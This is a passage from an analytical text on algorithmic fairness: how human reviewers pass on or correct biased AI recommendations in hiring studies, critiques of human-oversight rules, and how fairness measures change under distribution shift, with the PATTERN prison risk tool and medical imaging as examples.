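In an influential early experiment in 2019, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how risky it would be to release US defendants before trial. Those who saw a computer's risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and participants could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Using the score also led to higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. A test of the score alone would have missed this effect, which came from how people used the score.

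The European Commission's research centre later ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They then had the same people play a trust game, as a stand-in for borrowing. Each player received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to return to the lender. For each task, the researchers trained two models to predict who would be in the top 30%. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, sex and nationality. The "fair" model left out sex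 and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to that grade. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or how much that applicant had repaid.

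The researchers told users of the generic model that it took sex and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair model that it avoided this. The professionals followed both models equally, even though the warning was clearer than most real reviewers get.

Neither model had much influence. Even when the two grades differed by two points, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever model they had, but those with a model earned no more than those without one.

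This weak influence still changed how the professionals treated each sex. Without an AI, they favoured women over otherwise identical men. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The paper plots the sizes of these shifts but does not state them. A hypothetical example shows how a weak influence can matter. Suppose a model recommends the man in 80% of pairs made up of one man and one woman, and a reviewer who would otherwise choose at random follows it 55% of the time. She picks the man in 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% of pairs and the woman in 47%, a gap of 6 percentage points.

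The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. They had stated these beforehand, and Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians Italian ones. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their preferences and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. But these preferences influenced choices about as much without an AI as with either model, so a more cautious reading is that people kept their own preferences and gave the model's advice a little weight. The same result also counts against the researchers' worry that prejudiced people would use a fair model's advice to discriminate more precisely.

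In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The experiment's pay also favoured compliance, since it rewarded participants for following even the generic model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people do not resist discrimination when they earn more by going along with it than that they cannot recognise it.

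### Five CVs in four minutes

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 US residents recruited online. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. The other four were about equally qualified, so choosing three of them meant taking both candidates from one pair and only one from the other.

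All the candidates were men whose names and memberships of student and ethnic associations indicated their race. Each participant made one decision without an AI, then three with simulated recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such CVs. The table shows the share of AI recommendations that favoured White candidates and the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

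| AI's advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Always for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately for the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always for the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

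When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted slightly when its advice was completely one-sided. Even participants who called the advice poor were influenced by it. For high-status jobs, these participants were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the AI always recommended non-White candidates than when they had no AI.

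Before the screening, the researchers also had some participants take an implicit association test, a kind of test employers use in bias training. It measured how quickly people linked racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first seemed to make people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the evidence is too weak to recommend the test as a remedy.

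The design made it easy to follow the AI, because its recommendation could break a tie between four equally good candidates without lowering the quality of the people chosen. The participants received a flat fee, were not selected for their experience as recruiters, and believed that the study was about whether AI agreed with people and saved time. They chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 decisions, which suggests that many were rushing. The results show how strongly advice can influence hurried people who have no particular reason to doubt it, but they are weaker evidence about recruiters who have more time and a reputation to protect.

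### Recruiters and AI at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters in their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has given them a list of 100 candidates before they search. They can pick from the list and then search for more candidates, or ignore it and do the whole search themselves. The system hides names, photos, birth dates and sex.

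The data cover 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, counting everyone whose CV was available. Where people had not stated their sex, they inferred it from first names, a method that was highly accurate when tested on people who had stated it. The table gives the average ratios, where 1 means equal rates. For the AI, it counts only the top recommendations for each job, so if recruiters contacted five people, it counts the top five.

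| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.699 |
| AI's top recommendations, jobs where recruiters used its list | 0.710 |
| People contacted when recruiters ignored the list | 0.813 |
| People contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.854 |
| – those picked from the list | 0.791 |
| – those found in later searches | 0.876 |

The recruiters made the AI's selections more balanced. On the jobs where they used its list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, and the people the recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Both figures come from the same jobs, so differences between jobs cannot explain the improvement. The recruiters did not know the candidates' sex, though a CV may hint at it, so they may have valued different qualifications than the AI did rather than deliberately correcting its bias.

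It is less clear that using the AI made the recruiters fairer, because they decided for each job whether to use the list, partly according to the job's apparent difficulty and its industry. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts" because the ratio was 0.854 with the list and 0.813 without it. That is a gain of 0.041. The paper's text gives 0.063, which is the gain for the later searches alone.

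This could mislead. Suppose recruiters' ratio is 0.9 for every office job and 0.6 for every building job, whether or not they use the AI. They use it for 80 of 100 office jobs and 40 of 100 building jobs. The average ratio is then (80 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6)/120 = 0.80 with the AI and (20 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.6)/80 = 0.68 without it. The AI would seem to help women even though it had changed nothing.

Jobindex's figures show a sign of this problem. The AI's recommendations were more balanced on the jobs where recruiters used them (0.710) than on all jobs (0.699), so the ratio on the other jobs must have been roughly 0.68. Recruiters had no influence over these recommendations, so the difference of about 0.03 must come from the jobs themselves or their timing. That difference is roughly three-quarters the size of the 0.041 gain. Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the list for a random half of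 its vacancies.

A balanced total can also hide large differences between occupations, as it did at pymetrics. In 74 of the 87 job categories, recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women with CVs in the same category. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, and 1.39 in executive management. Jobindex has no data on whom employers hired, so the study cannot show whether the more balanced lists were also better.

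### Why the results differ

The three studies put reviewers in very different situations.

| | European Commission | Wilson and colleagues | Jobindex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Professionals in hiring and banking | People recruited online | Professional recruiters |
| Task | Choose one of two | Choose three of five | Pick from a list, then search a database |
| Signs of group membership | Sex and nationality stated | Names and associations | Names, photos and sex hidden |
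| Time and effort | 12 pairs in a row | Four minutes per job | About 106 CVs viewed per job |
| Reward | Depended on the chosen applicant's performance | Flat fee | Ordinary employment, with feedback from candidates |

Despite these differences, in most of the results the final choices lie somewhere between what the rule recommends and what the reviewers would have done alone. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people without an AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. With an AI that always did so, the figure was 90%, about four fifths of the way to the AI's 100%. At Jobindex, the recruiters' picks from the list had a ratio of 0.791, close to their usual 0.813 and only about a fifth of the way to the AI's 0.710. If this pattern holds, reviewers narrow a gap only when their own choices are more even than the rule's. In the Commission's experiment, professionals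 who would otherwise have favoured women ended up favouring men.

How far reviewers move towards the rule probably depends on their situation. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time and nothing to gain from disagreeing. Jobindex's recruiters could look for other candidates, and those they found this way were the most balanced group. Hiding candidates' sex also made it harder for recruiters to act on any preference for men or women. The selection became more balanced at every stage where a recruiter looked more closely. On jobs where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.734 for the people they saw in the results, 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

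Experienced reviewers are not always attentive. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with a better one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Qualified doctors also made almost no difference to the share of Black patients in the US health program that predicted costs.

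### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

One proposal for giving reviewers more time per case is to send them only the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of this: selective abstention, where the reviewer decides without seeing the uncertain prediction, and selective friction, where the reviewer sees it with a warning.

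They measure uncertainty by entropy. If p is the predicted chance of the outcome, the entropy is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 when the model is certain. At the invented bank, it is 0.94 for borrowers with one warning sign, who score 0.36. It is 0.72 for those with both signs and 0.24 for those with neither. If the bank sends cases with entropy above 0.9 to an officer, she reviews everyone with one warning sign, which is 25% of Group A but only 2.5% of Group B. The rule would have approved all these people, so the review can only delay their loans or turn an approval into a refusal. The officer doesn't see the reliable borrowers whom the rule wrongly refuses, because they all score 0.80 and their entropy of 0.72 is below the cutoff.

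Sargeant and colleagues argue that under UK equality law, a neutral threshold with such uneven effects could amount to unlawful discrimination. They consider warnings legally safer than withholding predictions, because everyone still gets a decision informed by the model. Warnings may not lead to better decisions, though, since people often find uncertainty hard to interpret.

### Do oversight rules excuse flawed systems?

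In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by letting agencies adopt faulty or controversial systems on the assumption that a human will catch the mistakes. When a system does harm, he said, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision. Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to review and approve this justification before the agency uses the system.

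Some regulators and researchers share part of this view. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the four-minute screening experiment, argues that rules calling for a human in the loop do not address AI's influence on that human. These concerns apply to laws such as the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

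One reply is that oversight works only under some conditions, which the law should specify. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and set out what an effective overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises these requirements as causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (having the necessary information), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk).

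This list helps to explain the failures. A loan officer has the power to reverse a refusal but lacks the knowledge to see a gap between groups. The Commission's professionals had the power and had been warned, but their pay gave them a reason to go along with the generic model. Even willing overseers can misunderstand the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops on overseeing an AI that graded tests, in which participants were drawn to regrading the tests themselves.

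Another reply is that people catch mistakes in single files, like the clerical error at the invented bank. That is a good reason to keep case review and let applicants appeal, but not to expect case review to close a gap between groups. Green mainly objects to adopting a system because of that expectation. The Jobindex results show that human review can help, but they come from measuring the combined process, which is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before adopting a system. He and his critics could therefore agree on a good deal, but they would still disagree about what should happen when nobody has tested the reviewers. Green has the better case there, because reviewers in the controlled experiments so often passed the bias on.

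### Testing the reviewer and the rule together

Kaya and Bogers recommend regular audits that compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together. An employer could do this by randomly assigning vacancies to the three arrangements and comparing selection rates, which requires no outcome labels.

The bank needs labels to learn whether its officers reverse wrong refusals equally often in both groups. It could give the officers old files that show the rule's recommendation but not the outcome. It needs 388 wrongly refused borrowers per group to tell a reversal rate of 50% from one of 40%. The rule wrongly refuses 10% of Group A and 4% of Group B, so the bank would have to search the records of about 3,880 past borrowers from Group A and 9,700 from Group B.

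The officers must also see correct refusals, because otherwise someone who reversed everything would get a perfect score. Four in five refusals are correct in real use, and keeping that proportion would require 3,880 files in total, or nearly 650 hours of work at ten minutes a file. Using equal numbers of correct and wrong refusals would take about 260 hours, but officers who noticed how many refusals were wrong might reverse more decisions than they would in their normal work.

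Once the rule is in use, the bank can record every reversal and compare the rates by group. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides this way and monitoring the final outcomes. If the rates differ, the bank can see which files to reread, though the difference does not prove that the officers are biased, since the rule may make more mistakes about one group. The records could also help in court. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove that a system unduly influenced its human overseer.

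Organisations could also show reviewers the pattern that isn't visible in single cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems sensible, but there is little evidence yet that it works.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole in invented cases. The average gap between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without an AI, 19 with one, and 14 with an AI and the chart. However, participants decided 8 cases in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and percentages based on fewer cases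 vary more by chance. The researchers concluded from a simulation that this did not matter. But deciding every case by coin toss would produce average gaps of 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly what they measured.

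## Why a test result can change on a new population

A test of a rule, with or without its reviewers, shows how it performs on particular people at a particular time. The invented bank measured false positive rates of 20% and 5% on borrowers from its existing branches, but a new branch in another city will serve different people. Computer scientists use the term distribution shift for any difference between the people or conditions in the test and those in use. A shift can widen, close or reverse a gap between groups even if the rule stays the same. Which measures remain useful depends on what has shifted.

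### Four kinds of shift

| What shifts | What it means | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of people | Some groups, or some kinds of applicant within a group, become more or less common | The new branch attracts fewer Group A applicants with both warning signs |
| Base rates within groups | More or fewer people have the outcome, but those who have it look the same on paper as before, and so do those who don't | A factory that mostly employs people from Group A closes, and more of them default |
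| The link between inputs and outcome | The same record says something different about a person | Local lenders report a missed payment after 5 days instead of 30 |
| Behaviour that responds to the rule | People act differently because the rule exists | Applicants hear about the debt limit and put off buying a car until the bank has approved their loan |

A change in the size of the groups does not by itself affect any comparison between them. If Group A makes up a tenth of the new branch's applicants instead of half, the bank's overall refusal rate falls from 35% to 23%, but the bank still refuses 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B.

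*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness by how little a model's results change when the population changes. In the paper's example, a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population grows from 0% to 100%, the overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40%, a change equal to the 40-point gap between the groups. A developer who keeps the gap small can therefore guarantee that the overall rate will change little under any future mix of groups, without having to predict the mix.

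The guarantee assumes that the people within each group stay the same. Changes in group proportions cannot create a gap between two groups that the rule previously treated alike, so it is doubtful that such changes are "the primary driver of deployment bias in practice", as Taturyan and colleagues claim. The pymetrics models more likely failed because applicants within each racial group differed from the test players.

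### When one group's base rate changes

Suppose a rule flags 80% of the people who have an outcome and 10% of those who don't, in each of two groups. In the city where the developers tested it, 20% of each group has the outcome. Of every 100 people in either group, the rule flags 16 of the 20 who have the outcome and 8 of the 80 who don't, for a total of 24. In a new city, 20% of one group still has the outcome, but 40% of the other does. Of every 100 people in that second group, the rule flags 32 of the 40 who have the outcome and 6 of the 60 who don't, for a total of 38.

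| Measure | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 24% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 32/40 or 16/20 = 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 8/80 = 10% | 6/60 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | 8/24 = 33% | 6/38 = 16% |
| False positive share | 8% | 6% |

The ratio of the two flag rates falls from 1 to 24/38, or 0.63. If a flag means an interview, the decision rule now fails the four-fifths rule. If a flag means a refused loan, the bank approves 62% of one group and 76% of the other, a ratio of 0.82, which passes.

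The two measures of mistaken flags move in the opposite direction. The group that the rule flags more often now has fewer wrongly flagged members, and each flag is more likely to be right. As in the COMPAS dispute, critics and vendors could both quote correct figures and still disagree.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove the general result in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume that, among people in the same group with the same outcome, the inputs follow the same pattern in both places. Group A's defaulters then look the same in the new city as in the old one, and so do its repayers. The rule uses only the inputs, and in some cases the group, so it flags the same share of defaulters and of repayers in each group as before. The true positive and false positive rates therefore stay the same, as does any fairness measure built only from them.

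Selection rates do not carry over. If p is a group's base rate, then

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

In the example, each extra percentage point on the base rate adds 0.7 points to the selection rate, because 0.7 is the difference between TPR and FPR. The positive predictive value changes too:

PPV = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The false discovery rate changes nonlinearly with the base rate, so a drop in the base rate can raise it sharply. At a base rate of 5%, the same rule would have a false discovery rate of 70%.

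Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful rule can keep selection rates equal in both populations only by coincidence. Each group's change in base rate, multiplied by that group's difference between TPR and FPR, would have to be the same. Asiaee and Aryan recommend measures based on error rates where base rates are likely to change. That advice is sound if their assumption holds, but a change in a group's base rate is not enough to establish that assumption.

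At the bank's new branch, only 31% of Group A's borrowers might default, instead of 50%. Perhaps there are fewer defaulters, but defaulters and repayers each show the warning signs as often as before, as Asiaee and Aryan assume. Or perhaps fewer applicants have warning signs, but those with the same signs default at the same rate as before. If 250 people in 1,000 show both signs, 250 show one and 500 show neither, the old default rates of 80%, 36% and 4% also give 31% overall.

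| Group A | Original test | Fewer defaulters, same records within each outcome | Fewer warning signs, same default rate at each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| Refused | 50% | 39% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 36% | 20% |

In the middle column the error rates stay the same but the scores become too high, while in the right-hand column the scores stay accurate but the error rates change. The assumption behind the middle column suits disease, because a disease causes the symptoms that a model reads. It suits lending less well, because heavy debts help to cause defaults. The bank could get some idea of which explanation is closer to the truth by checking whether it refuses 39% or 25% of Group A.

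### Bounding the worst gap

A tester who does not know how the new population will differ can ask how large the gap could get. Ehyaei and colleagues calculate the largest gap in any population within a set distance of the test data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is essentially the smallest average change to people's inputs that would turn one population into the other.

Suppose a simplified rule refuses anyone whose debts exceed 50% of yearly income, and it refuses 300 of the 1,000 people in each group. Fifty people in Group A are one percentage point below the cut-off, fifty in Group B are one point above it, and everyone else is further away. If the fifty in Group A owed about a point more and the fifty in Group B about a point less, the refusal rates would be 35% and 25%. The average change across all 2,000 people would be only 0.05 points. So the worst-case gap at a distance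 of 0.05 is 10 points, although the measured gap is zero.

No computer can check every possible population one by one, so the method uses a mathematical shortcut. It sets a penalty for each unit of change and checks, for each test case, whether moving that person across the cut-off would widen the gap by more than the penalty for the move. It then searches for the penalty per unit that gives the tightest bound.

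The gap in the new population is guaranteed not to exceed the calculated maximum only if that population lies within the chosen distance. Ehyaei and colleagues also work out how large the distance must be for the bound to cover, with high probability, the population from which a limited number of test cases was drawn. Their proofs assume that the outcome labels and group records are correct, and that people are not too densely concentrated near the cut-off.

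The test data don't show how much the next city's applicants differ from those tested, so somebody has to choose how large a difference, or distance, the guarantee should cover. If the distance is too short, the guarantee may not apply to the new city. If it is too long, the worst case may be too bad to be informative. Somebody also has to decide how to compare different inputs, for instance whether one missed payment counts as much as extra debt equal to a month's income. The bank could measure the distance from a sample of the new city's applicants, but it could also run the rule on that sample and count the refusals.

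The bound is also limited to populations with the same group sizes and base rates as the test, because the method does not allow anyone's group or outcome to change. The bound therefore does not cover the fall in the ratio from 1 to 0.63, whatever distance is used. Asiaee and Aryan instead change the base rates and hold the inputs fixed within each outcome. A real city may differ from the test population in both its base rates and its inputs within each outcome.

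### What happened in other states and hospitals

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, tested how much a model's fairness changes from one US state to another. They used a large US census survey to train models that predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model on data from one state, tested it there and in the 49 others, and compared the shares of white and Black people whose income it predicted to be above $50,000.

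Accuracy and the racial gap both varied widely from state to state, in no predictable direction. The researchers then gave each racial group its own cut-off so that the selection rates matched in the home state. In other states, the adjusted model often had a gap again. The adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Each model stayed fixed, so differences in the size of the racial groups cannot explain the changing gaps, and the people within the groups must also have differed from state to state.

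The year of the data mattered much less than the place. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year up to 2018, but its racial gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness adjustment. Ding and colleagues leave the reason open. Incomes and jobs probably differ more between Mississippi and Massachusetts than from one year to the next, at least over four years without a recession. Also, nobody used these models to make decisions, so people had no reason to change their behaviour in response.

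In medicine, a model's inputs can change along with its patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to train 3,456 models to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no finding. They measured how often each model missed an illness in groups defined by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. They then tested the models on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

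Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was far less consistent. In five of the 16 combinations of task and trait, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. When the task was fluid around the lungs and the trait was age, it was 0.98, so a hospital that knew this could have relied on the Boston ranking.

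For example, one model trained on the Californian images wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at nearly the same rate in California, with a difference of 0.1 points that chance could explain. In Boston the difference was 3.2 points, because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

These were error rates, which should carry over if images of equally ill patients look alike in both places. Evidently the images differed in ways that affected the model's output. The hospitals may use different scanners. They may also label images differently, since 40% of the Boston images were labelled "no finding" and only 10% of the Californian ones were. Yang and colleagues also describe choosing cut-offs separately for each dataset, which may explain part of the change. In statistical tests, they found that both base rates and the images themselves differed between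 hospitals for most demographic groups.

### A prison risk tool, reviewed year after year

A tool called PATTERN provides a longer record than the state and hospital examples, because the First Step Act of 2018 requires the US Justice Department to review it every year. The federal prison system uses PATTERN to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, based on their age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes. Prisoners with eligible offences earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release for every 30 days of programmes, and those in the lowest two of the four risk levels can earn another 5. A false positive can therefore delay a prisoner's release.

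The table compares men released in fiscal years 2018 and 2019. The outcome is a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years, and a medium or high rating counts as a positive. The 2018 figures come from the Office of Justice Programs review of March 2023, and the 2019 figures come from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

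| | White, 2018 | White, 2019 | Black, 2018 | Black, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high | 38% | 38% | 60% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 62% | 63% | 78% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 19% | 39% | 41% |
| False discovery rate | 28% | 28% | 30% | 34% |

In both years, among men who did not reoffend, Black men were about twice as likely as white men to have a medium or high rating. The main change was in the false discovery rate for Black men, and most of that change can be explained by a drop in their rate of reoffending. The published rates imply that about 54% of the Black men released in 2018 reoffended, compared with 50% of those released in 2019. Putting 50% into the base-rate formula with the 2018 error rates gives a false discovery rate of 33%, close to the actual 34%. White men's rate of reoffending fell by only about one percentage point, and their false discovery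 rate stayed the same.

The reviewers concentrate instead on comparing people with the same score. Black men released in 2018 were 5.0 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and those released in 2019 were 6.6 points less likely. The tool therefore overestimated Black men's risk relative to white men's, and the National Institute of Justice says that this error had also worsened in earlier reviews. The separate scale for violent offences underestimated Black men's risk relative to white men's. Black men released in 2018 were 3.7 points more likely to be arrested for a violent offence than white men with the same score, and those released in 2019 were 4.9 points more likely.

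Arrests depend on policing as well as behaviour, so part of the trend may reflect changes in whom the police arrested. The prison system is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a record of new convictions that could replace arrests as the outcome label.

Checking accuracy alone would have revealed little of this. One common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 in the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), and from 0.745 to 0.776 for people released in 2019.

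Yearly figures for smaller groups are less reliable. The false discovery rate for Black women rose from 39% to 46%, but chance could produce a change of that size because only about 240 of them had a medium or high rating in the first year and about 260 in the second.

None of these figures shows how prisoners respond to PATTERN, because everyone in them was released before the prison system began using it in January 2020. The reviewers calculated the scores from old records. Of the men whose risk level fell during their sentence, 36% reoffended, compared with 47% of those whose level stayed the same. Some men's levels fell simply because they got older, but completing programmes also lowers the score. Now that programmes bring credits, more prisoners have a reason to enrol whether or not they intend to change, so completing one may predict less about whether someone will reoffend than it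 used to. Or the programmes may work and reduce reoffending among people who would not have joined without the credits.

People released in the year ending September 2020 would provide the first evidence, though the pandemic and that summer's unrest also affected releases and arrests. As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* listed the August 2024 review of PATTERN as the latest.

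### Local tests, new cut-offs, retraining and monitoring

| Remedy | What it requires | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local test | Records of new applicants and their groups, plus outcomes for error rates | Shows which measures have changed | Outcomes can take years |
| New cut-offs | An estimate of local base rates | Corrects selection rates, or scores that are generally too high or too low | Cannot help if the inputs have lost their meaning |
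| Retraining | New outcome labels | Learns a changed link between inputs and outcome | May learn the same gap again |
| Monitoring | Continuing records of decisions, groups and outcomes | Detects later changes, including responses to the rule | The rule has already affected people |

The bank can test selection rates in the new city by running its rule on applicants there while its officers decide as before, without using the results. The usual sample-size formula gives only about 170 people per group to detect a difference between 24% and 38%, and the bank does not have to wait to see who repays.

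Two 2026 reviews suggest that such tests are still far from routine in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* notes that most models for kidney tumours come from a single hospital, and that performance often drops at another. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, on bedside ultrasound, finds that testing across sites and patient populations remains limited. In 2024, Yang and colleagues pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI and relied on the developer's assessment.

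If Asiaee and Aryan's assumption holds, the same unlabelled applicants can also be used to estimate the local base rate. The rule flags 38% of the group, and its known true and false positive rates are 80% and 10%, so the estimate is (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 40%. With 170 people, it could easily be 10 percentage points off. A flag rate outside the range of 10% to 80% by more than chance could explain would show that the assumption is wrong, but the assumption can also be wrong when the rate is within that range.

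The bank can then correct each person's score by multiplying their odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1. The base-rate odds rise from 0.2/0.8 to 0.4/0.6, a factor of 2.67, so the corrected odds are 2.67 and the corrected score is 2.67/3.67, or 0.73. Finally, the bank picks a cut-off for each group that makes the selection rates equal. Asiaee and Aryan report that this worked with little loss of accuracy, but they tried it only on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

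To equalize selection rates here, the rule can flag only 24 of the 100 people in a group with 40 true cases. With any method, it must miss at least 16 of those cases, so its true positive rate in that group can be at most 60%, while the rate in the other group remains 80%. Using separate cut-offs for each group may also count as disparate treatment in the United States.

Changing a risk tool's cut-offs can improve one measure of fairness without affecting another. In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut-offs between PATTERN's risk levels, and the National Institute of Justice says that this reduced the tool's racial impact. The change didn't alter anyone's score, so Black and white men with the same score still reoffended at different rates.

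Retraining has a mixed record too. The Justice Department rebuilt PATTERN with corrected data after finding errors in how the original version coded and scored its inputs. The new version "neither exacerbated nor solved" the racial differences between people with the same score. In the census experiments, training a separate model for each state instead of one for the whole country raised accuracy from 81.7% to 82.8% but narrowed the national racial gap only from 17.7 to 16.9 points. When each racial group had its own cut-off, the national gap was close to zero with either the state models or the single national model, and the state models were again about a point more accurate. With the single model, there could still be large gaps within states even when the national gap was near zero.

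More data of the same kind may not help either. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on about 50,000 people from 1994 with one trained on 1.6 million from 2018. The gap between white and Black people's true positive rates was 11.5 percentage points in the older data and 14.8 in the newer. The comparison is imperfect because the $50,000 income threshold was much higher in real terms in 1994, but it doesn't support the idea that a bigger dataset closes gaps by itself.

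Developers can also prepare for a new population before they know which one it will be. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only the original data, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and trait. On average, fairness gaps in the outside data were smaller when they chose the model whose internal values contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race than when they chose the model with the smallest gap in the original data. Their extremely small p-values seem to come from comparing resamples of the same 42 combinations, which exaggerates the certainty, so the rule is promising for X-rays but not yet for loans or hiring.

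Only monitoring can detect responses to the rule, because data from before its release cannot contain them. Flag rates by group are available every day, but error rates can't be calculated until outcomes are known. The men in PATTERN's latest review had all left prison by September 2019, but the reviewers needed three years of arrest records, and the results appeared in August 2024. A bank that makes three-year loans would face a similar delay. It can shorten the wait by tracking missed payments in the first few months, although these may not predict final default equally well in both groups. It can also limit how many people are at risk by starting with a pilot, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model whose measured bias then changed direction.

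## A live trial: Amsterdam's welfare-application model

An organisation can limit the harm from a rule whose behaviour changes in use by releasing the rule in stages, as Amsterdam did with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The model looked fair after the city corrected it, but it wrongly flagged different groups in a pilot, a limited period of live use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that there is little published evidence of how public-sector systems behave in use, which makes Amsterdam's unusually open records valuable.

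### From stored data to live cases

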